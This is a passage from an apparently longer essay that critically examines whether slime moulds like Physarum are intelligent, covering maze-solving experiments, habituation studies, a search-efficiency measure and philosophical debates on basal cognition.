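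Taken strictly, the claim is false for some of them. Fuerstman, Deschatelets and colleagues (2003), in *Solving Mazes Using Microfluidic Networks*, pumped dye through tiny channels and defined the best path as the one with the least resistance, so a wide channel can count as better than a shorter, narrower one. Even when all the corridors have the same width, the strongest current can lead away from the shortest path. Suppose one corridor of length 10 runs from the start to the exit, and a second, of length 1, splits into three branches that each run a further 10 to the exit. The first corridor is the shortest path, but about 70 per cent of the current goes into the second, because three branches together offer less resistance than one. Anyone who followed the strongest current from the start would walk 11, while anyone who followed Lee's numbers would walk 10.

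A chemical gradient can be misleading in the same way. In *Maze Solving Using Fatty Acid Chemistry*, Suzuno, Ueyama and colleagues (2014) modelled their gradient with the same equation that describes a steady current. In their experiments, dye coloured the shortest path in about 10 seconds but had spread along all the other paths after about 60 seconds.

The fluid in a slime mould also divides between routes as a current does, so at first most of it would go into the second corridor. But unlike the wires in a fixed copper circuit, the tubes widen and narrow in response to the flow, which can correct the initial split. The proof by Bonifaci and colleagues implies that, in the simplest model of the tubes, only the path of length 10 remains.

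A non-living network can also change itself. MIT Technology Review's *Memristor processor solves mazes* (2011) describes a design by Pershin and Di Ventra for a grid of memristors, electrical components whose resistance depends on the current that has already passed through them. A voltage between the maze's start and finish drives current through the memristors that connect them, which changes their state. So the slime mould differs from the copper maze because it can rebuild its network, but that ability alone isn't a sign of intelligence.

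Adamatzky also reports evidence against the idea that the living solvers simply follow gradients. A computer model of the plasmodium growing towards an oat flake always produced the shortest path, but the real organism did not. Recordings from 16 electrodes under another maze showed signs of communication between growing parts of the cell. It remained unclear how the organism stops growing along the longer routes.

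### Who did the work?

Clever Hans's questioner did the arithmetic, but the chemists didn't need to know the route through the droplet's maze. They put acid at the exit, and it spread through whatever corridors were open. They knew that the acid would spread this way and that a droplet would move along the gradient. The intelligence in that idea was theirs, and the droplet only traced the route. Suzuno and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that their dye particles "move passively" and that the method relies on "a globally imposed field".

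The epithelial cells did more, since they created the gradient as well as following it. *Self-Generated Gradients Yield Exceptionally Robust Steering Cues* (2020) concludes that self-generated gradients work quite differently from those imposed by an experimenter. If there is too much of the chemical for cells to detect a direction, they can break it down until a direction is detectable. But as *Moving the Research Forward* (2021) explains, some gradient is inevitable when cells in one place break down a plentiful attractant. An epithelial cell maps the maze by breaking down the attractant, so under Morgan's canon we can credit it with the map but not with planning. The mapping also depends on the researchers having supplied a lot of attractant beyond the exit and only a little in each dead end.

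Adamatzky first suggests that the mapper does all the computing, then doubts that anything in nature computes, because computation is a concept people invented. Without settling that question, we can still investigate who or what did the work by removing one contribution at a time and checking whether the solver still finds the route. In the original slime mould experiment, the plasmodium built and rebuilt its own network, but the researchers had set up the experiment so that it didn't have to search the maze.

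## Can a slime mould be trained, and what does it learn?

Researchers can train a slime mould to tolerate a bitter or salty surface that it would normally avoid. They haven't shown that it gets better at mazes with practice, although its fame for solving them tends to give that impression. Psychologists usually run a rat through the same maze many times and watch its errors fall, but Reid notes that slime mould researchers have used mazes only to study navigation.

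### How to test whether a plasmodium learns a maze

A test of maze learning would have to meet several conditions:

- The same plasmodium goes through the same maze several times, on fresh agar each time. On used agar, its old slime would lie along the correct route and tend to drive it into the wrong corridors.
- It gets faster or takes fewer wrong turns, compared with plasmodia that are equally old and hungry but new to the maze.
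- The improvement survives a break. It also shows up in a run without food, when there is no gradient to follow.
- The plasmodium then tries an unfamiliar maze. If it beats untrained plasmodia there too, it has learned something about mazes in general and not just one route. Psychologists call this transfer.

Kippenberger, Pipa and colleagues (2023), in *Learning in the Single-Cell Organism Physarum polycephalum*, came fairly close to such a test. They built a maze of five Y-shaped junctions in a row and put an oat flake at the end of the left arm of each of the first four. The fifth junction had no oat. If the plasmodium had learned that food was always on the left, it should still have gone left there.

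In 50 runs, the plasmodium reached the left tip first 79 per cent of the time at the second junction, 79 per cent at the third and 71 per cent at the fourth. At the fifth, it did so 41 per cent of the time, which is not reliably different from chance. Kippenberger and colleagues describe the plasmodium as "a quick learner" at the early junctions, but it could have found each oat there by following the oat's chemical gradient, without learning anything. Only the results from the fifth junction could distinguish between these explanations, and there the preference for the left disappeared. If the plasmodium's probability of going left had still been 70 per cent, a result as low as 41 per cent would have been very unlikely.

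The plasmodium may have been full by then, as the researchers suggest. That might explain why it didn't act on anything it had learned, but the experiment would still provide no good evidence of learning. A better design would keep the oats on the left for some plasmodia and vary the side at random for others. A plasmodium that merely follows gradients would do equally well in both conditions.

The team also soaked the oats in propofol, an anaesthetic that impairs memory in people. The preference for the oats weakened, falling to 54 per cent at the third junction. Memory loss could explain this, but a simpler explanation is that plasmodia avoid propofol. When the researchers offered it without food in one arm of a single Y, 75 per cent of plasmodia took the other arm.

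### Crossing bitter bridges

The best evidence that slime moulds learn comes from experiments with bridges rather than mazes. These experiments test for habituation, the weakening of a response to a harmless stimulus as it is repeated. For example, someone who moves beside a railway may wake at every train in the first week and sleep through them all by the third. Tired muscles or dulled senses can also weaken a response, so experimenters have to rule those out.

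In *Habituation in non-neural organisms*, Boisseau, Vogel and Dussutour (2016) placed each plasmodium at one end of a 13-millimetre agar bridge, with food at the other end. Once it had crossed and settled on the food, they moved it and the food to a new dish with a new bridge. They did this every day for five days. The bridge contained quinine for 140 plasmodia and caffeine for 70, and was plain agar for another 200. Quinine and caffeine are bitter, and plasmodia avoid them, but the researchers chose concentrations too low to do harm.

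On the first day, plasmodia facing plain agar took about an hour to enter the bridge and another hour to cross it. Those facing quinine waited two and a half hours, then took four hours to cross, stretching out a thin strand instead of a broad front. Those facing caffeine waited almost five hours, but then crossed as quickly as those on plain agar.

Over the following days, the plasmodia entered the bitter bridges sooner and spread more widely on them. Those trained on quinine came to cross about twice as fast. Some aversion remained on the sixth day, when they were still somewhat slower than plasmodia on plain agar, and those trained on caffeine still hesitated longer.

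Also on the sixth day, Boisseau and colleagues gave some of the trained plasmodia the other bitter substance. Plasmodia used to quinine avoided caffeine as strongly as untrained plasmodia did, and those used to caffeine likewise avoided quinine. If the plasmodia had just been tired, or had become better at crossing any bridge, they should have reacted less to both substances. After two days of plain bridges, the quinine group avoided quinine as strongly as on the first day, while the caffeine group's avoidance of caffeine had only partly returned.

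This is good evidence of habituation, but the same test shows that the learning is narrow. Training with one bitter substance did not help with another, so the learning did not transfer even between two very similar tasks. The experiment also does not rule out that the cell had become less sensitive only to quinine. Boisseau and colleagues themselves think the change probably happens where the cell detects the chemical, rather than at some central point.

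Yoneoka and Takamatsu (2023), working at a laboratory in Tokyo, later got a similar but weaker result in *Relation between learning process and morphology of transport tube network in plasmodium*. They trained plasmodia on quinine for four days. The area the plasmodia covered on the bridge clearly grew, but their speed increased significantly only when the researchers divided it by the speed of untrained plasmodia on the same day. The untrained plasmodia had tended to slow down over the experiment. Yoneoka and Takamatsu suspect that the food they used was less attractive than the food in the original experiment.

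Quanta Magazine's *Slime Molds Remember — but Do They Learn?* reports that Reid has said slime moulds learn by the classical definitions of habituation. That seems right, because those definitions concern behaviour, not its cause. Researchers have had to look inside the cell to find out what sort of learning this is.

### A memory made of salt

Boussard, Delescluse and colleagues (2019), in *Memory inception and preservation in slime moulds*, suggested that the salt a plasmodium absorbs may itself serve as its memory of salt. After six days on salted oat jelly, plasmodia crossed a salty bridge without any sign of aversion, and they contained about ten times as much sodium as plasmodia on ordinary food. Plasmodia with more sodium showed less aversion. When the salt-fed plasmodia went back to unsalted food, they got rid of most of the sodium over the same few days in which aversion had returned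 in earlier experiments.

The researchers then let trained plasmodia dry out. A drying plasmodium turns into a hard, dormant crust, which can revive in water months later. After a month of dormancy, 94 of 100 samples from trained plasmodia crossed a salty bridge within a day, against 54 of 98 from untrained ones. The crusts had kept some of their extra sodium, even when they dried on paper without salt.

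If absorbed salt is the memory, salt should create the memory without training. Boussard and colleagues put drops of salt water on untrained plasmodia and waited two hours for them to soak in. On salty agar, these plasmodia were as slow to set off as plasmodia that had absorbed pure water, but then spread faster. So the salt alone reproduced part of the effect of training. The drops did not lead to any food, which also makes it less likely that the plasmodia in the bridge experiments had simply learned to connect a repellent with the food beyond it.

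The team calls the absorbed salt a "circulating memory". Salt outside the cell normally slows it down by changing the voltage across its membrane, and the researchers suggest that salt inside may restore that voltage. If so, the absorbed salt would be both a record of past exposure and the reason the cell is less affected by salt outside. They don't know whether quinine and caffeine work in the same way, though many cells can take up and store such chemicals.

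### What passes between fused cells?

When two genetically identical plasmodia meet, they fuse. Vogel and Dussutour (2016), in *Direct transfer of learned behaviour via cell fusion in non-neural organisms*, used this to test whether an untrained plasmodium could acquire habituation from a trained one. They trained 2,190 plasmodia on salty bridges for five days while another 2,190 crossed plain ones. They then fused the plasmodia in groups of two, three or four and gave each group a salty bridge.

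Even one trained member made a group less averse to salt. The effect grew with the share of trained members up to about 40 per cent, then levelled off. At that point, groups took 47 per cent less time to cross than groups with no trained members. In mixed groups, an untrained member produced the first strand to reach the food 72 per cent of the time.

In another experiment, the researchers separated fused pairs of trained and untrained plasmodia. The untrained half still behaved like an untrained plasmodium after one hour of fusion, but did as well as the trained half after three. Veins joining the two became visible after about two hours, which suggests that something had to flow from one to the other.

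Vogel and Dussutour describe this as one individual passing a learned behaviour to another. Reid objects that the fused plasmodia are no longer separate individuals, because their contents have mixed. The separation experiment partly answers this objection, since it ends with two plasmodia again. But both now contain fluid from the trained one, so the process is more like a transfusion than teaching.

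The researchers argue that simple dilution can't explain the effect, because halving the share of trained plasmodia does not halve the habituation. That result rules out only a substance whose effect is proportional to its concentration. If the effect reaches its maximum at a moderate concentration, diluting the substance would produce the same result. Absorbed salt could be such a substance, but the fusion experiment did not measure it.

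### More than a stored chemical?

Yoneoka and Takamatsu found signs that the layout of the tubes also matters. During quinine training, the network on the food usually changed from a branching tree to a mesh. After the fourth day, they cut some of the trained networks into three parts and let the wounds heal. They turned others by 90 or 180 degrees before offering the next bridge. Both treatments made the plasmodia slower and less spread out on quinine. Injury can't be the whole explanation, because turning a plasmodium does not injure it, and cutting had little effect on the area that untrained plasmodia covered on plain agar.

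If the stored chemical were the entire memory, these plasmodia, which still contained it, should have behaved as before. Perhaps the chemical alters the network, and the network then helps the cell across. But the mesh may have formed for a simpler reason. Plasmodia trained on quinine tended to withdraw from the bridge after crossing, which left them on an isolated patch of food, where meshes tend to form anyway.

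Nishi, Tero and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical modeling for a primitive form of habituation in an amoeba*, show that habituation to quinine needs very little machinery. Their model divides the plasmodium into a front and a rear, with pressures p₁ and p₂. The cell moves forward at a speed proportional to p₂ − p₁, because the higher pressure at the rear pushes fluid towards the front. A chemical controls the pressures, so they change as it is made, breaks down and spreads between the two parts:

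dp₁/dt = d(p₂ − p₁) + g₁ − a₁p₁

dp₂/dt = rd(p₁ − p₂) + g₂ − a₂p₂

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the pressures change. On the right, d measures how fast the chemical spreads, r is the ratio of the front's volume to the rear's, the g terms are production and the a terms are breakdown. Quinine touches only the front, where it raises both g₁ and a₁. The model produces habituation in these steps:

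1. Quinine increases production at the front. The pressure there rises and the cell slows down.
2. Some of the extra chemical spreads to the rear, so the pressure rises there as well.
3. After the crossing, the difference between front and rear soon returns to normal. The cell therefore moves at its usual speed on plain agar, but both pressures remain slightly raised.
4. At the next quinine bridge, there is more of the chemical at both ends. Because quinine speeds up breakdown at the front, more is lost there than at the rear. The front's pressure therefore gains less on the rear's, and the cell slows down less.

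With the values that best fit the data from Boisseau and colleagues, a disturbance in the pressure difference between front and rear falls by half in about an hour and a quarter. A pressure rise shared by both takes about 31 hours to fall by half, so roughly a third of it is left after two days. This is why the model forgets over a couple of days of plain bridges. The rear pressure never rises by more than about 4 per cent, which is probably why changing some of the model's values by 5 per cent alters the crossing times a great deal. Even with those changes, the crossings still get faster with training and slower again after a rest.

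Specialists list ten hallmarks of habituation, and Nishi and colleagues built the model to reproduce two of them, the weakening response and its recovery. It also weakly reproduces two more. The model does not habituate faster when the stimulus is more frequent, and it has no long-term memory, so it can't account for plasmodia that still tolerate salt after a month of dormancy. The researchers have not identified the chemical either, though ATP and calcium are among the candidates. Still, if two short equations can produce a fading response that later recovers, that pattern alone is weak evidence of anything more complicated inside the cell.

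### When salt training backfires

Smith-Ferguson, Burnham and Beekman (2021), in *Experience shapes future foraging decisions in a brainless organism*, found that slime moulds avoided salt more after repeated exposure, rather than getting used to it as in other studies. They repeatedly exposed plasmodia to salt, light or lavender, then let them choose whether to face the same thing again for better food. A response that grows stronger with repeated exposure is called sensitisation, and it also counts as a form of learning.

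According to Reid, Smith-Ferguson and colleagues suggest the difference may have arisen because their plasmodia accumulated more salt under repeated rather than continuous exposure. Boussard and colleagues did use continuous exposure, but Vogel and Dussutour used a separate salty bridge on each of five days and still found habituation, so repetition alone can't explain the difference.

The amount of salt might explain the conflicting results. Boussard and colleagues found that plasmodia containing more sodium were less averse to salt, so the effect would have to reverse at some higher level, perhaps where salt begins to damage the cell. Researchers could test this by training plasmodia on a range of salt concentrations in one laboratory and measuring the sodium in each plasmodium. Until then, it is safer to say that salt changes a plasmodium's later response to salt than that a plasmodium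 learns to ignore it.

### Expecting the cold

Saigusa and colleagues reported in 2008 that a plasmodium can pick up a rhythm. Plasmodia slow down in cold, dry air. In Reid's account, the researchers exposed them to short spells of this air at regular intervals, such as once an hour. After three spells, plasmodia slowed down when the fourth was due, even though the air had not changed.

When no more cold spells came, the plasmodia went back to moving steadily. But a single new spell, even six hours later, made them slow down again at the old interval. So they had kept some record of the interval while moving normally.

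Absorbing a chemical can't explain this, since the cell has to keep time. Reid suggests that it might use its own rhythmic contractions as a clock, much as rats seem to time intervals with an internal rhythm, but nobody had tested this when he wrote. Habituation alone can't explain the behaviour either, because the plasmodium responded to an event before it happened, though only to the next in a series of identical events.

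### Can it learn that one thing signals another?

Pavlov's dogs began to salivate at a sound that had regularly come before food. This is associative learning. It is more useful than habituation because it lets an animal use one event to predict another. When Reid reviewed the field in 2023, he knew of only one published claim that *Physarum* could learn this way.

Shirakawa and colleagues claimed in *An associative learning experiment using the plasmodium of Physarum polycephalum* (2011) that a slime mould can learn by association. Plasmodia normally prefer warmth. The researchers gave them food in a cold place, and afterwards the trained plasmodia seemed to prefer the cold, while untrained ones avoided it. They called the evidence preliminary and have since conceded that it has simpler explanations.

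Reid reports that Audrey Dussutour, who also worked on the bridge experiments, thinks that if the plasmodia learned anything, they probably just got used to the cold. Temperature affects a plasmodium's metabolism, speed and how it senses and absorbs chemicals, so a spell in the cold could change its later movements without any learning. Loy and colleagues judged the data insufficient to show that the training had worked.

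A control group would help to separate these explanations. Its plasmodia would get the same amounts of cold and food, but never together. If cold alone is responsible, both groups should change equally. If plasmodia learn that cold signals food, only the group that got cold and food together should start to seek out the cold.

*Physarum* may be unable to learn associations. Smith-Ferguson and colleagues argue that its way of life gives it little need to, and suspect that other attempts have failed without being published. They accept that nobody has tested the question thoroughly. Being a single cell does not seem to rule out associative learning, because Carrasco-Pujante and colleagues reported evidence of associative conditioning in other amoebae in 2021.

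### Crystals, gels and neurons

Non-living materials can also habituate. *Habituation based synaptic plasticity and organismic learning in a quantum perovskite* compares the slime mould with a crystalline compound of samarium, nickel and oxygen, whose response to a stimulus weakens with repetition. The behaviour that defines habituation is much the same in both, but it benefits only the slime mould, which can reach food sooner once it stops avoiding harmless salt.

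Other researchers have tried to train unusual materials on a more demanding task, the video game Pong, in which a player moves a paddle to return a ball. In 2024 Strong and colleagues connected a water-rich polymer gel to a simple version of the game. Electrodes stimulated the gel at places that corresponded to the ball's position, and currents measured in the gel controlled the paddle. The gel's accuracy improved by up to about 10 per cent as it played. During play, the distribution of ions in the gel changed. The ions move under an electric field and are slow to move back, so earlier play influences later currents.

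Kagan and colleagues had done something similar in 2022 with neurons grown from human stem cells or taken from mouse embryos. They grew the cells on an array of electrodes, which signalled where the ball was and picked up the activity that moved the paddle. The neurons received a brief, regular stimulus when the paddle hit the ball and an irregular one when it missed. Within five minutes, rallies were getting longer and the cultures' electrical activity had become organised differently.

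With this feedback, what the neurons did affected what happened to them next, so the experiment was more like training an animal than the bridge experiments were. But longer rallies at Pong don't show whether the neurons or the gel would also do better at another game.

The title of the neuron paper said that the cells "exhibit sentience", which caused more argument than the game did. Kagan and colleagues meant that the cells responded to sensory input through internal processes that adapt. A slime mould that gets used to quinine would also be sentient by that definition. Most people take sentience to mean the ability to feel things such as pain or pleasure, and longer rallies are not evidence of that. Balci and colleagues objected in 2023 to the claims of intelligence and sentience.

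## Is a slime mould intelligent in a limited sense?

Part of the case for calling *Physarum* intelligent is that it solves mazes and gets used to quinine. It also chooses between foods, and some of these choices are harder to explain without intelligence than maze-solving is.

### The case for yes

Researchers who study sensing, memory and decisions in organisms without brains call their field basal cognition. Pamela Lyon, Michael Levin and colleagues set out the programme in *Reframing cognition* (2021). They start with how simple organisms get to know their surroundings, exploit them and avoid harm, then work up to organisms that evolved later, whereas psychologists have usually started with people and asked which animals resemble them.

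Reid gives two reasons for this approach. First, the world is changing and dangerous, so every organism could benefit from gathering and storing information about it. Second, nervous systems evolved from much older signalling pathways, which neurons mainly made faster, so it would be odd if everything we call cognition had begun with the first neuron.

Reid's review describes several experiments on how *Physarum* makes decisions. Latty and Beekman gave plasmodia a choice between poor food in the dark and richer food under strong light, which harms them. The plasmodia chose the poor food unless the richer food was at least five times as concentrated. Dussutour and colleagues laid out 11 foods, none of which had the ratio of protein to carbohydrate that suits a plasmodium best. The plasmodia spread over several foods at once, in a combination that brought them close to that ratio.

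A harder test is the two-armed bandit problem, named after the slot machine. A gambler with two machines has to keep deciding whether to stay with the one that has paid out or try the other, which might pay better. Reid and others placed plasmodia between two strips of agar with different amounts of food along them. Each plasmodium explored both strips before giving one up. The researchers compared this behaviour with ten possible rules. The simplest was to keep moving in the same direction, and the most complex was the Gittins index, a calculation that provably gives the best results. The rule that fitted best was of intermediate complexity, and under it the plasmodium explores each strip with a probability proportional to the number of rewards found there so far. This rule does nearly as well as the Gittins index and needs no central control, because each part of the cell only has to do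 more of whatever has led to food nearby.

The slime mould also makes some of the same mistakes as animals. Latty and Beekman found two options that plasmodia liked equally, one with more food and the other with less light. When the researchers added a third, inferior option, the plasmodia's preference between the first two changed. Scientists had attributed such irrational choices to particular brain regions or to the brain's reward system, but a slime mould has no brain.

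These experiments are better evidence of intelligence than solving a maze is. An oil droplet follows whatever gradient is in front of it, but a plasmodium's choice between the strips depended on what it had found in each. Reid traces most of the organism's behaviour to the rhythmic contractions that drive fluid through its tubes. A single mechanism that handles so many feeding problems is impressive, but it gives us no reason to expect the organism to succeed at anything except feeding.

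Vallverdú, Dussutour and colleagues (2018) go further, setting out to "rehabilitate" the slime mould from a piece of living electronics to a "creature of thoughts". One of the colleagues was Adamatzky, whose survey of maze solvers had included slime moulds alongside electric currents.

In *Bioelectric networks*, Levin also argues from development that cognition is a matter of degree. Each of us started as a single egg cell and gradually became an adult who can reason about imaginary worlds. But this gradual change doesn't show that the egg cell had a little cognition to begin with, because an ability can develop gradually from nothing, as when a child learns to read.

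### Does cognition require the ability to be wrong?

The philosopher Fred Adams thinks that describing cells and plants as learning, remembering and deciding changes what those words mean. Adams accepts that cells respond to information in useful ways, but thinks cognition requires representations, which are internal states that stand for something and present it in a particular way. For example, someone can believe that the morning star is bright without believing that the evening star is, although both are Venus. Representations must also be able to be false. A tree's rings carry information about its age, but if a drought leaves one ring missing, only the person counting makes a mistake.

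In *Physarum*, the most likely candidate for a false representation comes from the experiment with regular cold spells. The plasmodia slowed down when the fourth spell was due, although it never came. We could call this a false expectation, or we could compare the plasmodium to an alarm clock that rings on a public holiday, where the only mistake is the owner's. Unlike the clock, the plasmodia stopped slowing down after a while, as if they had corrected themselves, but an oscillation also dies out when nothing drives it. No experiment on *Physarum* comes close to showing that it represents one thing in two different ways.

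In *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, Chis-Ciure and Levin answer Adams with the example of flatworms. A flatworm that loses its head and tail normally grows back one of each. After researchers briefly altered the pattern of voltages across a worm's body, it still looked normal, with one head. But when they cut off its head and tail, the middle piece grew two heads, and it did so again after later cuts. The voltage pattern therefore reflects the body the worm will build if injured, rather than the body it has now. Chis-Ciure and Levin regard this as a simple representation of a situation that doesn't exist yet, and they add that growing tissue can make errors.

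This reply meets part of Adams's standard, because the pattern and the present body can differ. It is less clear that the pattern can be *false*. A builder's plan for a two-storey house isn't false while the house still has only one storey, and wouldn't be false if the client had wanted a bungalow. In any case, a flatworm is an animal with a brain, and nobody has found a similar pattern in *Physarum*.

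In *Are plants cognitive?*, Segundo-Ortin and Calvo dispute Adams's standard, which they think reflects preconceptions about human beings. They argue from experiments on anticipation, learning and memory that plants may be literally cognitive. Adams's standard may well be too human-centred, but anyone who drops it needs another reason not to count an alarm clock as cognitive.

### Similar behaviour and shared ancestry

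In *What Could Cognition Be, If Not Human Cognition?*, Carrie Figdor (2022) objects on evolutionary grounds to the "freewheeling" way in which researchers assign cognitive abilities to organisms by function alone. For example, basal cognition researchers define decision-making roughly as combining information from several sources and acting on it. Slime moulds and people both do this, but it isn't necessarily the same trait in both.

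Biologists decide whether two traits are the same by tracing their ancestry. A narwhal's tusk and a human canine are the same tooth in this sense, although they look and work differently. A fly's eye and a mouse's eye both detect light, and related genes help to build them, but they are not the same organ. The claim that slime moulds and people share an ability to decide would need evidence that this ability survived all the changes in body structure in both lineages since their common ancestor. Figdor concludes only that similar behaviour isn't enough to establish basal cognition, not that basal cognition is false.

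Chis-Ciure and Levin reply that calling a system cognitive is a claim about which tools work on it, and that such descriptions are justified by the discoveries they lead to. That is a sensible way to choose a research method, but it doesn't answer Figdor, because a description can be useful for two organisms even if their abilities evolved separately. This matters to anyone who wants to learn about people by studying slime moulds. If the irrational choices of slime moulds and people have separate origins, an explanation of one may not apply to the other.

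Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims (2025), in *On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary*, take a position between the two sides. They point out that the biologist Ernst Mayr once called the search for shared genes in distant relatives "quite futile", but researchers later found that many animals use the same family of genes, the *Hox* genes, to lay out the body from head to tail. Shared mechanisms for memory or decisions could be found in the same way. But they warn against assuming from the start that every living thing has cognition. That assumption would mean cognition began with life itself, so experiments on slime moulds could not help show where it began.

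Loy and colleagues think the evidence is too weak. Their 2021 review covered claims of associative learning in bacteria, single-celled *Paramecium* and *Physarum*, and found clear limits and results that others had not fully replicated. Chis-Ciure and Levin welcome the correction. They also quote the biologist Lars Chittka, who sees no clear line between simple learning and cognition, since the same neural circuits can handle both simple associations and logical rules. But Chittka's point doesn't make up for the missing results, and *Physarum* has no neural circuits. The habituation experiments are a better reply because they don't depend on association. As Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims note, they are evidence that at least one simple form of learning doesn't require neurons.

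### How much better than chance?

Chis-Ciure and Levin hope to get past some of these disputes by measuring intelligence as efficiency in searching. They borrow from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who described human problem-solving as a search through possible situations. To define a problem, a researcher has to specify five things:

- the states the system can be in
- the moves it can make, and what each one costs
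- the moves that are impossible
- how good each state is for the system
- how many steps ahead the system can look

The researcher then compares the system with a blind searcher, which moves at random under the same conditions:

K = log₁₀(cost of blind search / cost of the agent's search)

K compares the time, energy or number of steps a system needs for a search with what a random search would need. A system that does no better than chance has a K of 0, and each additional point means that it needs a tenth as much.

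Chis-Ciure and Levin calculate K for an amoeba that follows a chemical signal over 100 micrometres, about ten times its own length. The amoeba is *Dictyostelium*, a slime mould that, unlike *Physarum*, feeds as separate microscopic cells. They estimate from measurements of how far these cells wander without a signal that a blind search would take 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. They put the directed journey at about 100 seconds. The amoeba is therefore 150 to 200 times as efficient as a blind search, which gives a K between 2.18 and 2.30. They estimate that it achieves this while looking only about a third of a second ahead.

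These figures are rough. Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge that another common formula for the random walk halves the time for the blind search and lowers K to about 1.9 to 2.0. The time given for the directed journey also looks too short. Their paper describes the amoeba as pushing out a 3-micrometre protrusion about every 15 seconds. If it advances one protrusion at a time, it needs about 500 seconds, and K is only about 1.5 or 1.6.

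A simpler example makes it easier to see what K measures. Imagine a corridor with a wall behind the start and food 100 steps away. A blind walker tosses a coin before each step to decide whether to go forwards or back. At the wall it can only go forwards, so it needs one step to reach square 1. Let eₖ be the average number of steps it needs to get from square k to the next square for the first time. It takes one step, and half the time that step is backwards, in which case it has to make up two squares:

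eₖ = 1 + ½(eₖ₋₁ + eₖ), so eₖ = eₖ₋₁ + 2

The averages are therefore 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. The first 100 odd numbers add up to 100², so the blind walker needs 10,000 steps on average. A walker that follows the smell of the food needs 100, which gives a K of 2. The same calculation works for other corridors:

| Length of corridor | Blind walker, average steps | Gradient follower, steps | K |
|---|---|---|---|
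| 10 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 100 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 3 |

A high K may only mean that the corridor was long. The follower does the same thing in all three corridors, but its K rises from 1 to 3 because longer corridors slow down the blind walker much more than the follower. This counts against Chis-Ciure and Levin's claim that K corrects for how hard the task is.

Their most striking result has a similar weakness. Barium chloride destroys a flatworm's head, but a worm left in it for 37 days grows a new head that tolerates the chemical. The new head differs from a normal one in its amounts of about 2,700 gene products. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that the worm had to find the right ten to change. There are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ sets of ten, and the worm's stem cells would take 10²⁰ years to try them all at random, so K is about 21. This calculation counts only one set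 as right. Nobody knows how many sets would work, but if a billion would, a blind search would succeed a billion times sooner and K would be about 12. Chis-Ciure and Levin say that K is "only as good as the null model", meaning the blind search they compare the worm with.

### The droplet's score

An oil droplet that drifts down the 100-step corridor along an acidity gradient also takes 100 steps, so it has the same K of 2.

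A possible answer comes from Chis-Ciure and Levin's definition of a problem, in which how good a state is depends on the system's own "intrinsic goals or viability criteria". An amoeba that never finds food will starve, but nothing bad happens to a droplet that ends up far from the acid. So the amoeba has a problem to solve and the droplet arguably doesn't.

The difference is real, but K doesn't measure it. The formula uses only the two costs, which are the same for the droplet as for a cell that takes the same path. Someone has to decide whether the droplet has a goal before calculating K, so the result can't be used to decide that. Chis-Ciure and Levin can't easily rule the droplet out, because they hold that claims about cognition depend partly on the observer and that cognition might begin with networks of molecules or even materials. They could consistently accept the droplet's score,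 but then "intelligent" would mean no more than "faster than a random walk" and would also apply to a ball rolling downhill.

K also applies to only one problem at a time. If the smell of the food leaks through a wall and is strongest in a dead end, the follower goes in and stays there, while the blind walker eventually stumbles out and reaches the food. The follower's search never ends, so its K drops below zero and keeps falling the longer we wait. The same follower had a K of 2 in the first corridor.

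We also can't measure a system's range by adding up its scores. The blind walker takes 20,000 steps to get through two 100-step corridors in a row, with a door that shuts between them, and the follower takes 200. K for the whole route is therefore still 2, not the 4 we would get by adding the two corridors' scores. K values add up only when the savings at each stage multiply. A measure of general intelligence has to cover many different problems and specify how much each one counts.

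Chis-Ciure and Levin end by asking what could count as cognition if the quantity they measured doesn't. A sceptic can leave that question open and call the quantity "search efficiency", as they do. It is worth measuring, and it allows a fair comparison between two organisms in the same corridor.

### Which disagreements are about facts?

Suppose two biologists accept every result about *Physarum* and make the same predictions about every future experiment, but only one of them calls it intelligent. No experiment could settle their dispute, because they disagree only about what the word "intelligent" means.

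Much of the argument over whether slime moulds are intelligent is about what the word means. In an essay for Times Higher Education, Nakagaki notes that "one-cellular" is an insult in Japan, then asks whether a slime mould might be intelligent after all. Nakagaki thinks that all living things process information unconsciously, as a cyclist does when balancing, and that the answer depends on whether this counts as intelligence. In *What Are We Talking About When We Talk About Cognition?*, Figdor (2024) distinguishes three ideas of cognition, which come from human minds, from computing and AI, and from evolutionary biology. Someone using the first can deny that a slime mould has cognition while someone using the second says it does, without either being wrong about slime moulds.

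According to Reid, Smith-Ferguson and Beekman use the research on *Physarum* to argue for dropping the word "intelligence" altogether and talking about "various forms of information processing" instead. Reid is more worried about definitions that exclude slime moulds, because researchers who study animals could then ignore the results. Dropping the word for animals as well would avoid that problem. The term "information processing" also covers thermostats, but it is unlikely to lead anyone to conclude that thermostats think.

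The philosopher Colin Allen thinks the term "cognition" is too general to be worth defining precisely. Lee suggests in *What is cognitive about plant cognition* that the idea may be most useful as a guide to studying particular abilities and their causes, whether or not plants are truly cognitive.

Other disagreements are about facts, and experiments could settle them:

- Can *Physarum* learn that one event signals another? Loy and colleagues doubt the evidence so far, and a well-controlled experiment could change their minds.
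- Do slime moulds and animals make similar choices because they inherited the same machinery? Biologists could look for that machinery in organisms on the branches between them.
- Does anything inside a plasmodium stand for something absent, and does the plasmodium correct it when it turns out to be wrong? Adams's definition is a choice of words, but whether a slime mould meets it is partly a matter of fact.

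The choice of word still matters because people draw conclusions from it. In *Kinds of Intelligence*, Halina objects to dividing organisms into intelligent ones and mere machines, and treats "intelligence" as a loose umbrella term. But Halina also reports that researchers usually use the word to mean something like general intelligence, including the ability to apply skills in new situations. Anyone who hears that a slime mould is intelligent will probably expect it to have this kind of intelligence.

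So far the evidence doesn't support that expectation, since even tolerance of quinine didn't carry over to caffeine. There is much better evidence that *Physarum* feeds flexibly. It weighs food against danger, balances its diet and spends more effort where it has found more food. It is reasonable to call it an intelligent forager in that limited sense, as long as this isn't taken to mean it would be good at anything else.

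## When does success at one task predict success at others?

Someone who solves a difficult maze quickly will probably also do fairly well at mental arithmetic or a vocabulary test. People who score above average on one mental test tend to score above average on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* describes this pattern as one of the most replicated findings in psychological science.

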